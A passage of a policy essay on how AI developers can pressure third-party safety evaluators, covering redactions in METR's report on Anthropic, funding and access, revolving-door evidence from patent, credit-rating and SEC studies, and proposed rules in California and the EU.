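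Neither body of law governs a contract between METR and Anthropic, but they offer very different tests for the November redactions. Nearly all of the redactions would pass the *Argus Leader* test, because Anthropic keeps such information private and shared it on the understanding that it could redact it. Under the general test for chemicals, Anthropic would have to show probable competitive harm. It could perhaps do so for estimates of algorithmic progress, but might find it harder for a general description of a bottleneck that every developer faces. A rule like the one for health and safety studies would require more disclosure, since METR's evidence was about risk. But training methods are the AI equivalent of a manufacturing process, so even the chemicals law might protect much of what Anthropic removed.

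### Reasons for each redaction

The simplest practice to borrow is the written justification for each redaction. The developer would state what kind of information it had removed, who could use it, how that would cause harm, and why a vaguer description would not be enough. Anthropic has not publicly given any justification like this. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked the company for the full METR report or, failing that, an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White replied on December 4 with a single reason for all the redactions, that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic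 was still assessing.

Requiring a separate reason for each redaction would probably discourage the most careless ones. It would do less to stop a determined company, which can always write a plausible reason, so someone has to check the reasons. Checking a sample can be enough. If a reviewer picks a quarter of the claims at random, a developer that makes one unfounded claim has a 25% chance of having it examined. With five unfounded claims, the chance that the reviewer examines at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, and with ten it is 94%. These odds deter a developer only if the reviewer can recognize an unfounded claim and making one has consequences, such as a full review of the remaining claims.

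### An outside decision

The evaluator is the wrong person to do this checking. METR has sometimes done something close to it for Anthropic's own reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could compare them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covered the redactions in the public version. In November, however, the cuts were to METR's own report, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation for its next one.

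If a neutral adjudicator decided disputes over redactions, the evaluator would not have to choose between a fuller report and a good relationship with the developer. The developer and the evaluation body would each submit a short case, and the adjudicator would read the disputed passages in private. This is probably the strongest protection against pressure over redactions. It would work even if the evaluator was timid, provided that every redaction above a certain size went to the adjudicator automatically.

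Choosing an adjudicator is harder. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the foundation controls OpenAI and so is hardly neutral. Byrne's committee is independent of Anthropic and does not need its goodwill. Byrne (2026) replied to White the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a reason to withhold material from the public does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. That is a fair answer to the claim about rivals, as long as the committee can keep the material secret. But politicians would struggle to judge whether a training statistic is useful to a competitor. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would compel disclosure but again leave politicians to make that judgment.

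Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff for the job, but it also depends on developers for access. A small panel of retired industry researchers with no shares in any developer might do better. Developers would have to agree in advance to accept its decisions, or a law would have to require them to. The panel would also need a deadline of perhaps two weeks, or a developer could use any dispute to delay publication.

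### Expiry dates

Ten years of protection would be far too long in AI, where a model can be obsolete within months. A default of six or twelve months would suit most commercial details better. A developer that wanted longer would have to ask again and explain why the information was still sensitive.

An expiry date helps least when readers need the evidence immediately. Details of Anthropic's bottlenecks in October 2026 will still be interesting a year later, but they would be more useful now to a legislator deciding whether to regulate AI that speeds up its own development. Still, an expiry date has some effect from the start, because evaluators have more reason to describe the evidence accurately if they know outsiders will see it within a year.

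Security details need a different rule for when they can be published. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and evaluators could do the same for a vulnerability in a monitoring system. Some information should never be published, such as instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Saying what a redaction changes

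A right to say that a redaction affects a conclusion is the least burdensome of these remedies, and evaluators have already used it. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the published report omitted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the omissions had affected the conclusions. In November 2026, METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. Without that right, the two reports might have looked equally complete. Byrne could ask for the missing evidence only because METR had disclosed its removal.

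The statement would be more useful if evaluators also gave the conclusion they would have reached from the public evidence alone. METR (2026) did nearly this in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. The reviewers agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. They would probably have disagreed if they had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. Such a sentence reveals no trade secrets. In the November assessment, it would have shown readers how much the hidden evidence had changed METR's estimate, which Mowshowitz had to guess.

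The right also has to cover evidence that a developer never puts in a report. If it applied only to redacted text, developers would have an incentive to leave sensitive evidence out of the first draft. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public material, including internal tests and a staff survey, but Anthropic did not ask for METR's opinion on any specific redactions in it, so METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

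## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator whose own job is safe can still hurt colleagues by writing a harsh report. Suppose an evaluation body has 30 staff and gets 40% of its income from one developer. If the developer doesn't renew the contract, about 12 of the evaluator's colleagues may lose their jobs. This can matter even if nobody makes a threat, because everyone in a small organization knows which contract funds their salaries, and the manager who reads the draft may also negotiate the renewal.

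A developer's power to decide who evaluates its models works much like the power to pay evaluators, even when no money is involved. The developer can invite a different body to test its next model, leaving a team that has spent a year learning its systems with little to do.

One remedy is to have someone other than the company under review choose and pay the evaluator. Four economists tested this with pollution auditors in India, and it worked well.

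### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

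Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At the average price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

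The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a reformed system:

| | 240 ordinary plants | 233 reformed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays whatever price it agrees with the auditor | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
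| Checks | Very few | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay depends on accuracy |

The engineers typically did their repeat measurements, or back-checks, 10 days after the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay the same. Late that year the engineers also back-checked a sample of ordinary plants, so the researchers could see how accurate the usual reports were.

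Auditors reported that 93% of ordinary plants were within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%, but some continued. At reformed plants, 39% of particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

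Some firms audited plants under both the old and the new terms, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones. Comparing the same firms helps address the concern that more honest firms had signed up for the reformed system. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the back-check readings, pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. The within-firm result is the most encouraging one for AI evaluation, because it suggests that much of the false reporting came from the terms of the work, not the character of the people doing it.

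About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, though capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

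The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Accurate audits changed what plants did where the audits were likely to have consequences. An accurate report from METR has no such enforcement behind it, so better evaluations might not make AI models safer unless someone acts on the findings.

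### Four changes at once

Every reformed plant received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and the researchers expected some to fail without the others. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, auditors could still win work by being known for leniency. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they would still be tempted to skip measurements.

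The evidence on two parts of the package, back-checks and pay for accuracy, is weaker. Reported pollution at reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay began to depend on accuracy, with no such jump at ordinary plants. Audit firms also seemed to report more accurately at ordinary plants after a recent back-check of one of their clients. The researchers did not randomize either comparison, and neither shows the effect of having someone else choose and pay the auditor. The case for those two changes therefore rests on the success of the whole package and on economic reasoning. The reasoning is good, but the Gujarat experiment didn't test those changes without the rest of the package.

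The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade if, for example, the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Too few evaluators to draw from

The Gujarat study involved 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more volunteered than the researchers needed. In AI evaluation, perhaps two or three bodies have the skills and security to examine a particular risk in an unreleased model. A random draw from such a short list is easy to defeat, because a developer that could reject two candidates would decide a draw from three, while hardly affecting one from 42. OpenAI already approves individual Transluce staff members, partly on security grounds.

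Because the field is small, evaluators also deal with the same developers repeatedly. A Gujarat auditor who angered one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but an evaluation body that angers one leading developer may lose a fifth of the companies worth evaluating.

Back-checks would be harder as well. A second team could rerun an automated hacking test on the same model and compare scores, but it would also need access, and this would add to the demand on a small pool of people. When evaluators judge how likely a model is to deceive its developer, though, two careful teams can honestly disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, they would have a reason to guess what the other team would write. It makes more sense to back-check only the test results and not the overall judgment.

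The kind of dishonesty differs too. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up numbers, which people do deliberately and can stop when they no longer profit from it. The less conscious bias that Moore and colleagues found appeared even in people on a flat fee, so a central pool would reduce it only if it also stopped evaluators from thinking of the developer as their client. An embedded evaluator who has worked in the developer's offices for months may find that hard.

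Moving evaluators between developers more often would also have a drawback, because they would have less time to learn how each developer works. A pollution audit took about three days a year, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business.

Finally, the law required Gujarat's plants to submit audits. A plant that failed to do so risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, although about 30% of the plants in the study still submitted no audit in a given year. An AI developer, by contrast, could usually decline to take part if it disliked the evaluator it was assigned.

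### Where evaluators' money comes from

Some of the best-known AI evaluators avoid taking fees from developers. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. As of November 2026, it had never done a paid evaluation. The policy, which follows the AEF-1 standard for third-party evaluators, would allow one if Transluce disclosed the payment, but it rules out any funding that gives the funder editorial control.

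Donations from employees are much safer than a contract. No executive can cancel them to punish a report, and people who give money to an evaluator probably want it to be rigorous. Still, 38% of revenue is a lot for a nonprofit to lose. If the donors' wealth is mostly in their employer's shares, a finding that damages the company could also leave them with less to give.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave Transluce five times as much as OpenAI's own employees did. OpenAI could therefore dismiss a harsh report from Transluce's current work there as biased toward Anthropic, even if the report was right. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees. Disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't help an evaluator who is worried about next year's budget.

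Free use of models is also a kind of payment, as are the computing credits that Transluce accepts, because evaluators who run thousands of long tests would otherwise face a large bill. A grant could cover that bill for publicly sold models, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased ones.

A big firm could better afford to lose an evaluation contract, but it may have other, more valuable business with the same developer. In December 2025, Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture announced a joint business group built around Claude and said they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. An Accenture employee evaluating Claude would be judging a product that many colleagues were helping clients adopt. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the best-known case of this conflict, in which Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting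 fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

Paying for evaluations centrally would not remove this sort of conflict, because the money at risk comes from the evaluation firm's other work for the developer. Whoever assigned evaluators would also have to exclude firms with large contracts elsewhere in the developer's business, which would further reduce the already small number of firms to choose from.

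### California's two laws

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluation. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. It takes effect on January 1 and sets requirements for the organizations' expertise, according to a California State Senate press release. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405, the bill covered audits that other state laws require, so its effect would depend on how many such laws California passes.

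Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article by Khari Johnson, describes the problem these laws leave open. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who backed both laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Evaluators had told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in." She asked what they were avoiding saying as a result. Her account is secondhand and names nobody, but it is some of the most direct public evidence that AI evaluators feel this pressure.

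A registry limits who can do the work, but companies can still pick whichever registered auditor they prefer. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors also had to meet required qualifications and could lose their certification, yet auditors still filed false reports. California's registry may do better if the state actually removes bad auditors, but the Gujarat results are a reason not to expect much from certification alone.

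Written standards could also help, because an evaluator who can point to a published threshold can more easily refuse a change than one defending a personal judgment. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a commission that would write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard." If a state later wanted to assign auditors at random, it could draw them from the registry.

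Newsom also asked four experts for advice: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reported that one proposal under consideration would require companies to admit embedded third parties to verify safety frameworks and independently assess safety evaluations.

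Newsom's AI safety recommendations, released on November 18, call for independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). This would be hard to do without embedded evaluators, because a model in training exists only on its developer's computers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. A bill called the Assure Act would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

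Such a law would stop a developer from keeping every evaluator out, a big improvement on the current voluntary arrangements. But Gujarat's plants were also required to have an audit, and letting them choose the auditor seems to have been enough to make the reports unreliable. If California requires embedded evaluators but lets each developer choose its own, a lenient evaluation body could end up with a secure long-term post. The state would do better to make the choice itself.

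If California were to choose the evaluators itself, it would first need more evaluation organizations to choose from. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its existing AI safety law, concludes that the state will have to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

### Experts appointed by the European Commission

The EU has gone further in taking the choice away from developers by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Under draft rules from March 2026, the Commission could demand that these experts get the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging that would let the developer track the tests.

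Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but found the draft weak on independence. Under the draft, the Commission should consider whether an expert and a developer shared owners, managers, staff or resources, or had a contract in the previous 12 months. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency looks back three years at its experts' jobs in industry, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for five years of declared interests. The draft also said only that the Commission should take these criteria into account, and it did not require experts to declare conflicts.

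For AI, the draft's omission of research funding and arrangements for computing access matters more than the length of the period. An evaluation body that had used a developer's models free of charge for years, with no contract that met the definition, might therefore have counted as independent.

Uuk's own proposal shows how much the shortage of evaluators limits the options. It would bar experts with current ties to any developer, but until August 2028 it would let people come straight from a developer's staff. After that, a conflicting tie to any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. This is a reasonable compromise, though for the first two years a developer's recent employees could judge its models. Uuk also wants the Commission to pay for training and fund independent evaluation bodies, which would address the shortage more directly.

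Even a perfect appointment process covers only one evaluation. Afterwards, the expert may return to an evaluation body that depends on developers voluntarily granting access for the rest of its work. If the expert's report for the Commission was harsh, the developer could decline to invite that body to later evaluations. The Commission could reduce this risk by appointing academics whose work doesn't depend on early access, or by hiring experts for several years at a time.

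### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, from $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

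This is the closest AI proposal to the Gujarat reforms, but it lacks back-checks. The fund could afford them. If five companies each paid the $10 million minimum, the fund would receive $50 million a year, five times the budget of the US government's AI testing center. Spending a fifth of that on repeating tests would leave $40 million for the original evaluations.

The plan also calls for rotation, so that no assessor works with one company for too long. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, probably because an auditor leaving one plant still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired by the next. Rotation makes more sense once a fund controls the assignments, but with so few evaluators it could mean replacing the only team that understands a developer's systems.

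A larger weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could get the fund started. A developer that disliked the fund's assessors could stop paying, and the fund's managers would know this when choosing the next assessors. The pressure would then fall on the managers instead of the evaluators, which is some improvement because one harsh report is less likely to decide a payment that supports dozens of evaluations. A levy set by law would be better still, since no company could withdraw from it.

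### Future access

None of these financial rules stops a developer from refusing to give an evaluator access again. In the original example from the model of the evaluator's choice, the reasons to report in full came to 20, against a 0.3 chance of losing 80 and a forgone gain of 10. Suppose that 30 of the 80 is lost money and 50 is lost access (these numbers are also invented).

| Reform | Loss the developer can still cause | Reasons to soften | Result |
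|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 34 | Softened |
| Pooled funding only | 50 | 25 | Softened |
| Guaranteed access only | 30 | 19 | Full report |
| Both | 0 | 10 | Full report |

If evaluators stood to lose mainly fees when a developer dropped them, pooled funding would be enough to protect them, but guaranteed access would not. A body such as METR takes no fees, so nearly all it would lose is probably access, and a fund would do little to protect its evaluators from a developer. Government institutes are in a similar position. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, but it still needs developers to share models before release.

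Businesses that build products on a developer's model face a similar problem. Uuk warns that they may be afraid to complain to the Commission, because the developer could respond by worsening their access, raising prices or ending the service. A developer can also worsen an evaluator's access without ending it, by lowering usage limits or slowing answers, which is much harder to prove than a refusal of access.

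A legal right of access is the strongest protection, but developers could provide some of it voluntarily. A developer could promise an evaluation body access to its next three major models, on the same terms as any other evaluator, and agree to end the arrangement early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach. The evaluators could then write a harsh report on the first model without losing access to the second. They would again fear losing access as the third evaluation approached, so a neutral party should decide on renewal, or at least publish the developer's reasons for refusing it. Nobody has tested such a commitment in AI, but it would copy an important feature of the Gujarat reforms, under which a plant could not dismiss its auditor over a bad report.

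Evaluation bodies can, without anyone's permission, keep the people who negotiate access and funding apart from the people who approve findings. An evaluator who doesn't know that a renewal is due next week can't worry about it. In an organization of 30 people, though, most staff will probably hear how the negotiations are going.

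## Job offers, shareholdings and personal ties

Keeping evaluators away from access negotiations doesn't help if one of them hopes to work for the developer. Many have good reason to, because a leading developer can pay much more than a nonprofit or a government, and part of the pay is in shares. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was preparing for a stock market launch that Chan and Huamani reported could be the biggest ever, so a job offer from the company could have been worth a fortune.

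The prospect of a job can sway an evaluator even if the developer makes no threat or promise. Suppose an evaluator is finishing a report on an AI model in October and plans to apply to its developer in January. Even if the developer doesn't know about the plan, the evaluator knows that the people who read the report will probably also read the application, and may soften the report as a result. In the model of the evaluator's choice, the hoped-for job counts toward G, the forgone gain.

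Job prospects could plausibly make reviewers tougher instead, because employers want skilled people and a reviewer can show skill by finding problems that others missed. If a harsh report in the original example improved the evaluator's prospects instead of hurting them, G would change from 10 to −10. The reasons to soften would then fall from 34 to 14, below the 20 for reporting in full, and the evaluator would no longer soften the finding.

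### Reviewers who changed sides

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies examiners at the US patent office, some of whom leave to join the law firms that file patent applications. Examiners have little say over which applications they receive, so the paper can compare how an examiner treated a future employer with how that examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer.

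Patent examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 60 of 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 if they came from a future employer.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that an examiner might plausibly have wanted to join but didn't. Much of the leniency extended to these firms too, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Hope of a job explains this pattern better than the more innocent possibility that firms hire examiners who already thought well of their work.

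Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, followed credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same company, both in the run-up to the move and earlier. In the run-up, the analysts' ratings of their future employers became too generous, by an average of a fraction of a notch (the smallest step on a rating scale). Their ratings of other companies showed no sign of this.

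Other studies support the argument that job prospects encourage rigor. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, examined how accurately analysts at the rating agency Moody's rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans between 2000 and 2009. Those who went on to join investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. Banks may have hired the best analysts, so this doesn't prove that the hope of a job made anyone more careful. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks mainly reward leniency. The advantage largely disappeared, however, for the fairly small group of securities that an analyst's own future employer was selling.

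In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and 284 of its accounting cases from 1990 to 2007. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal charges followed, and whether the case named the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues. The researchers also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

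These results conflict less than they seem to. An SEC lawyer who wins a large penalty hurts the accused company, not the law firm that might later hire the lawyer, whereas a patent examiner who rejects an application hurts a firm that might hire the examiner. Kempf's analysts were generally more careful than their peers, but not with their future employers, and the analysts in the Cornaggia study were generous only to their future employers. The danger seems to arise mainly when reviewers judge a company they want to join.

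AI evaluators are often in that position, because the companies they judge are also the main private employers of people with their skills. A developer's safety team may want to hire someone who found a flaw its own tests missed, but its executives may be less keen on someone who publicly announced the flaw a week before a launch. An ambitious evaluator could therefore run excellent tests and describe the results gently. The studies of patents and ratings measured only final decisions, so they can't separate the effect on testing from the effect on reporting. If these effects differ in AI, an evaluator's wording would be a bigger concern than the raw scores.

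An evaluator who judges OpenAI while hoping to join Anthropic is more like the SEC lawyers, and may even have a reason to be too harsh.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

Close contact can also change an evaluator's judgment even when there is no prospect of a job. Anthropic compares its METR team to resident bank examiners, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has an unusually candid record of how such examiners behaved.

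In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed staff in confidence. He reported that the New York Fed deferred to the banks it supervised, that examiners feared contradicting their bosses, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. One employee said they had seen examiners begin to identify with a bank within three weeks of starting work there. Beim recommended hiring experts who weren't afraid to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

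Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, was one of the people the New York Fed hired next. She joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and examined how the bank handled conflicts of interest. One deal she reviewed was the sale of the energy company El Paso to Kinder Morgan. Goldman had advised El Paso while owning a large stake in Kinder Morgan. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. Her superior disagreed, pointing to a passage on conflicts in Goldman's published code of conduct, and pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months.

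Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The news organization ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. In one, the team discussed a Goldman transaction with the Spanish bank Santander that her superior considered legal but shady. After a rather gentle meeting with Goldman about the deal, a Fed employee suggested assuring Goldman that their questions weren't criticism, so that it wouldn't be discouraged from disclosing such things in future.

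The Fed's staff worried about losing Goldman's cooperation even though they had a legal right to the bank's information. METR's staff have no such right at Anthropic, so they have more reason to worry.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance. She sued in 2013. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014, mainly because the statute Segarra relied on protects people who report violations of law, and the Fed's guidance on conflicts was only advisory. The judge had told both sides that her own husband, a lawyer, was advising Goldman on another matter, and the judge stayed on the case. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether Segarra had been right about Goldman.

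Beim's account is more useful than Segarra's for judging how common the problem was, because it drew on many interviews and the New York Fed had commissioned it. But neither account lets us separate the effect of working inside a bank from that of timid managers at headquarters. Segarra worked inside Goldman too, yet she didn't soften her finding, and it was her superiors who wanted it changed.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

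Some evaluators already know a developer's staff well before they start working in its offices. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies." METR added that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts staff from some AI developers.

In the essay, Gyges compares METR to an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and similar ties between the two firms' managers would also be a problem. Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic altogether. Gyges also notes that Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked in some of its early work, used to run Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela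 Amodei. Several prominent METR employees also came from Coefficient Giving.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends this to other evaluation bodies and describes staff moving freely between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran an AI program at the charity Longview Philanthropy and now heads Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety research. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for their closeness to the movement.

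Personal ties can bias an evaluator for or against a developer. A friend at Anthropic might make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass the company, while a background in a movement that fears AI might make the same person too ready to find danger. Friends at a company may also talk more frankly than strangers would, which helps an evaluator who depends on what staff disclose.

In its published work, METR doesn't seem to favor its friends. It has given Anthropic's safeguards little credit and complained about the November redactions. But Gyges is right that readers can't tell how much harsher a team of strangers would have been. The essay suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This is a good idea because the review would be cheap and wouldn't need a developer's consent.

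*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points to METR's own disclosure that one of the evaluators in its November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The patent examiners and rating analysts were too generous in the same situation.

It's harder than usual to say which way the talks would have biased this report, because METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up might alarm a regulator but might also please an investor shortly before a share sale. There is no evidence that the talks changed the report.

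METR's conflict policy has a sensible test for such cases. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment." Many outsiders would probably trust an assessment materially less if someone who worked on it had discussed a job with the company under review, unless they knew that the person had played a minor part in the work.

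METR deserves credit for telling its readers, but disclosure alone is a weak remedy. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 when the payment was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. Disclosure seems to have made them feel freer to exaggerate, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

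In later, more encouraging experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. Evaluators can usually choose when to start talking about a job, so requiring them to disclose such talks publicly might persuade some to wait until the report is out.

### The AEF-1 standard

The main standard for evaluators' independence is AEF-1, which dates from December 2025. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation, and fill in a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, wrote the standard. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says METR helped launch it.

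The bodies that must meet the standard therefore helped write it. This is common in young professions, and outsiders would have struggled to write a workable standard, but it makes outside criticism of the details more valuable.

Bak-Coleman's first post prompted people involved in the Forum to point to AEF-1 as their answer. The second post, from December 3, takes the standard apart. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, which leaves out most of the ways in which a job can matter:

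| Tie | What AEF-1's specific provisions require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current job with the developer or a direct competitor | The checklist asks about it | None given |
| Talks about a future job | Nothing | The METR evaluator in talks with Anthropic |
| Job that ended recently | Nothing | Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its spring review, which covered OpenAI |
| Consulting work that has ended | Nothing | Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o |
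| Competitor's stake in the evaluation body | Disclosure, but no ban | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI |

Nothing suggests that any of these people or organizations let the tie affect their work. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire or has any say in how Goodfire is run.

A past job can also bias someone against a former employer. *Wired* reported in 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI out of frustration that its economic research was turning into advocacy. If so, OpenAI would have more reason than the public to ask for a disclosure.

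Bak-Coleman illustrates the point about family with a story in which an evaluator gives his shares to his sister. She still works at the company and offers him a job during the evaluation. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch this. The second post also criticizes the standard for not addressing future access and for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

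The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers most of these cases already, and METR disclosed the job talks although the checklist had no question about them. But a general duty leaves the person with the conflict to decide whether to disclose it, and they may honestly think it unimportant. A direct question is much harder to overlook, so the Forum could add one to the checklist about jobs, consulting and job talks within a fixed period.

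That period could be long, because disclosure places little burden on evaluators. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. A four-year period would cover most of the careers that worry Bak-Coleman without excluding anyone from the work.

The AI Evaluator Forum does not appear to have answered the second post publicly. In its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), it asks evaluation organizations to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. This wouldn't cover the usual case, in which an individual hopes for a job and nobody attaches conditions to it.

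### Stepping aside

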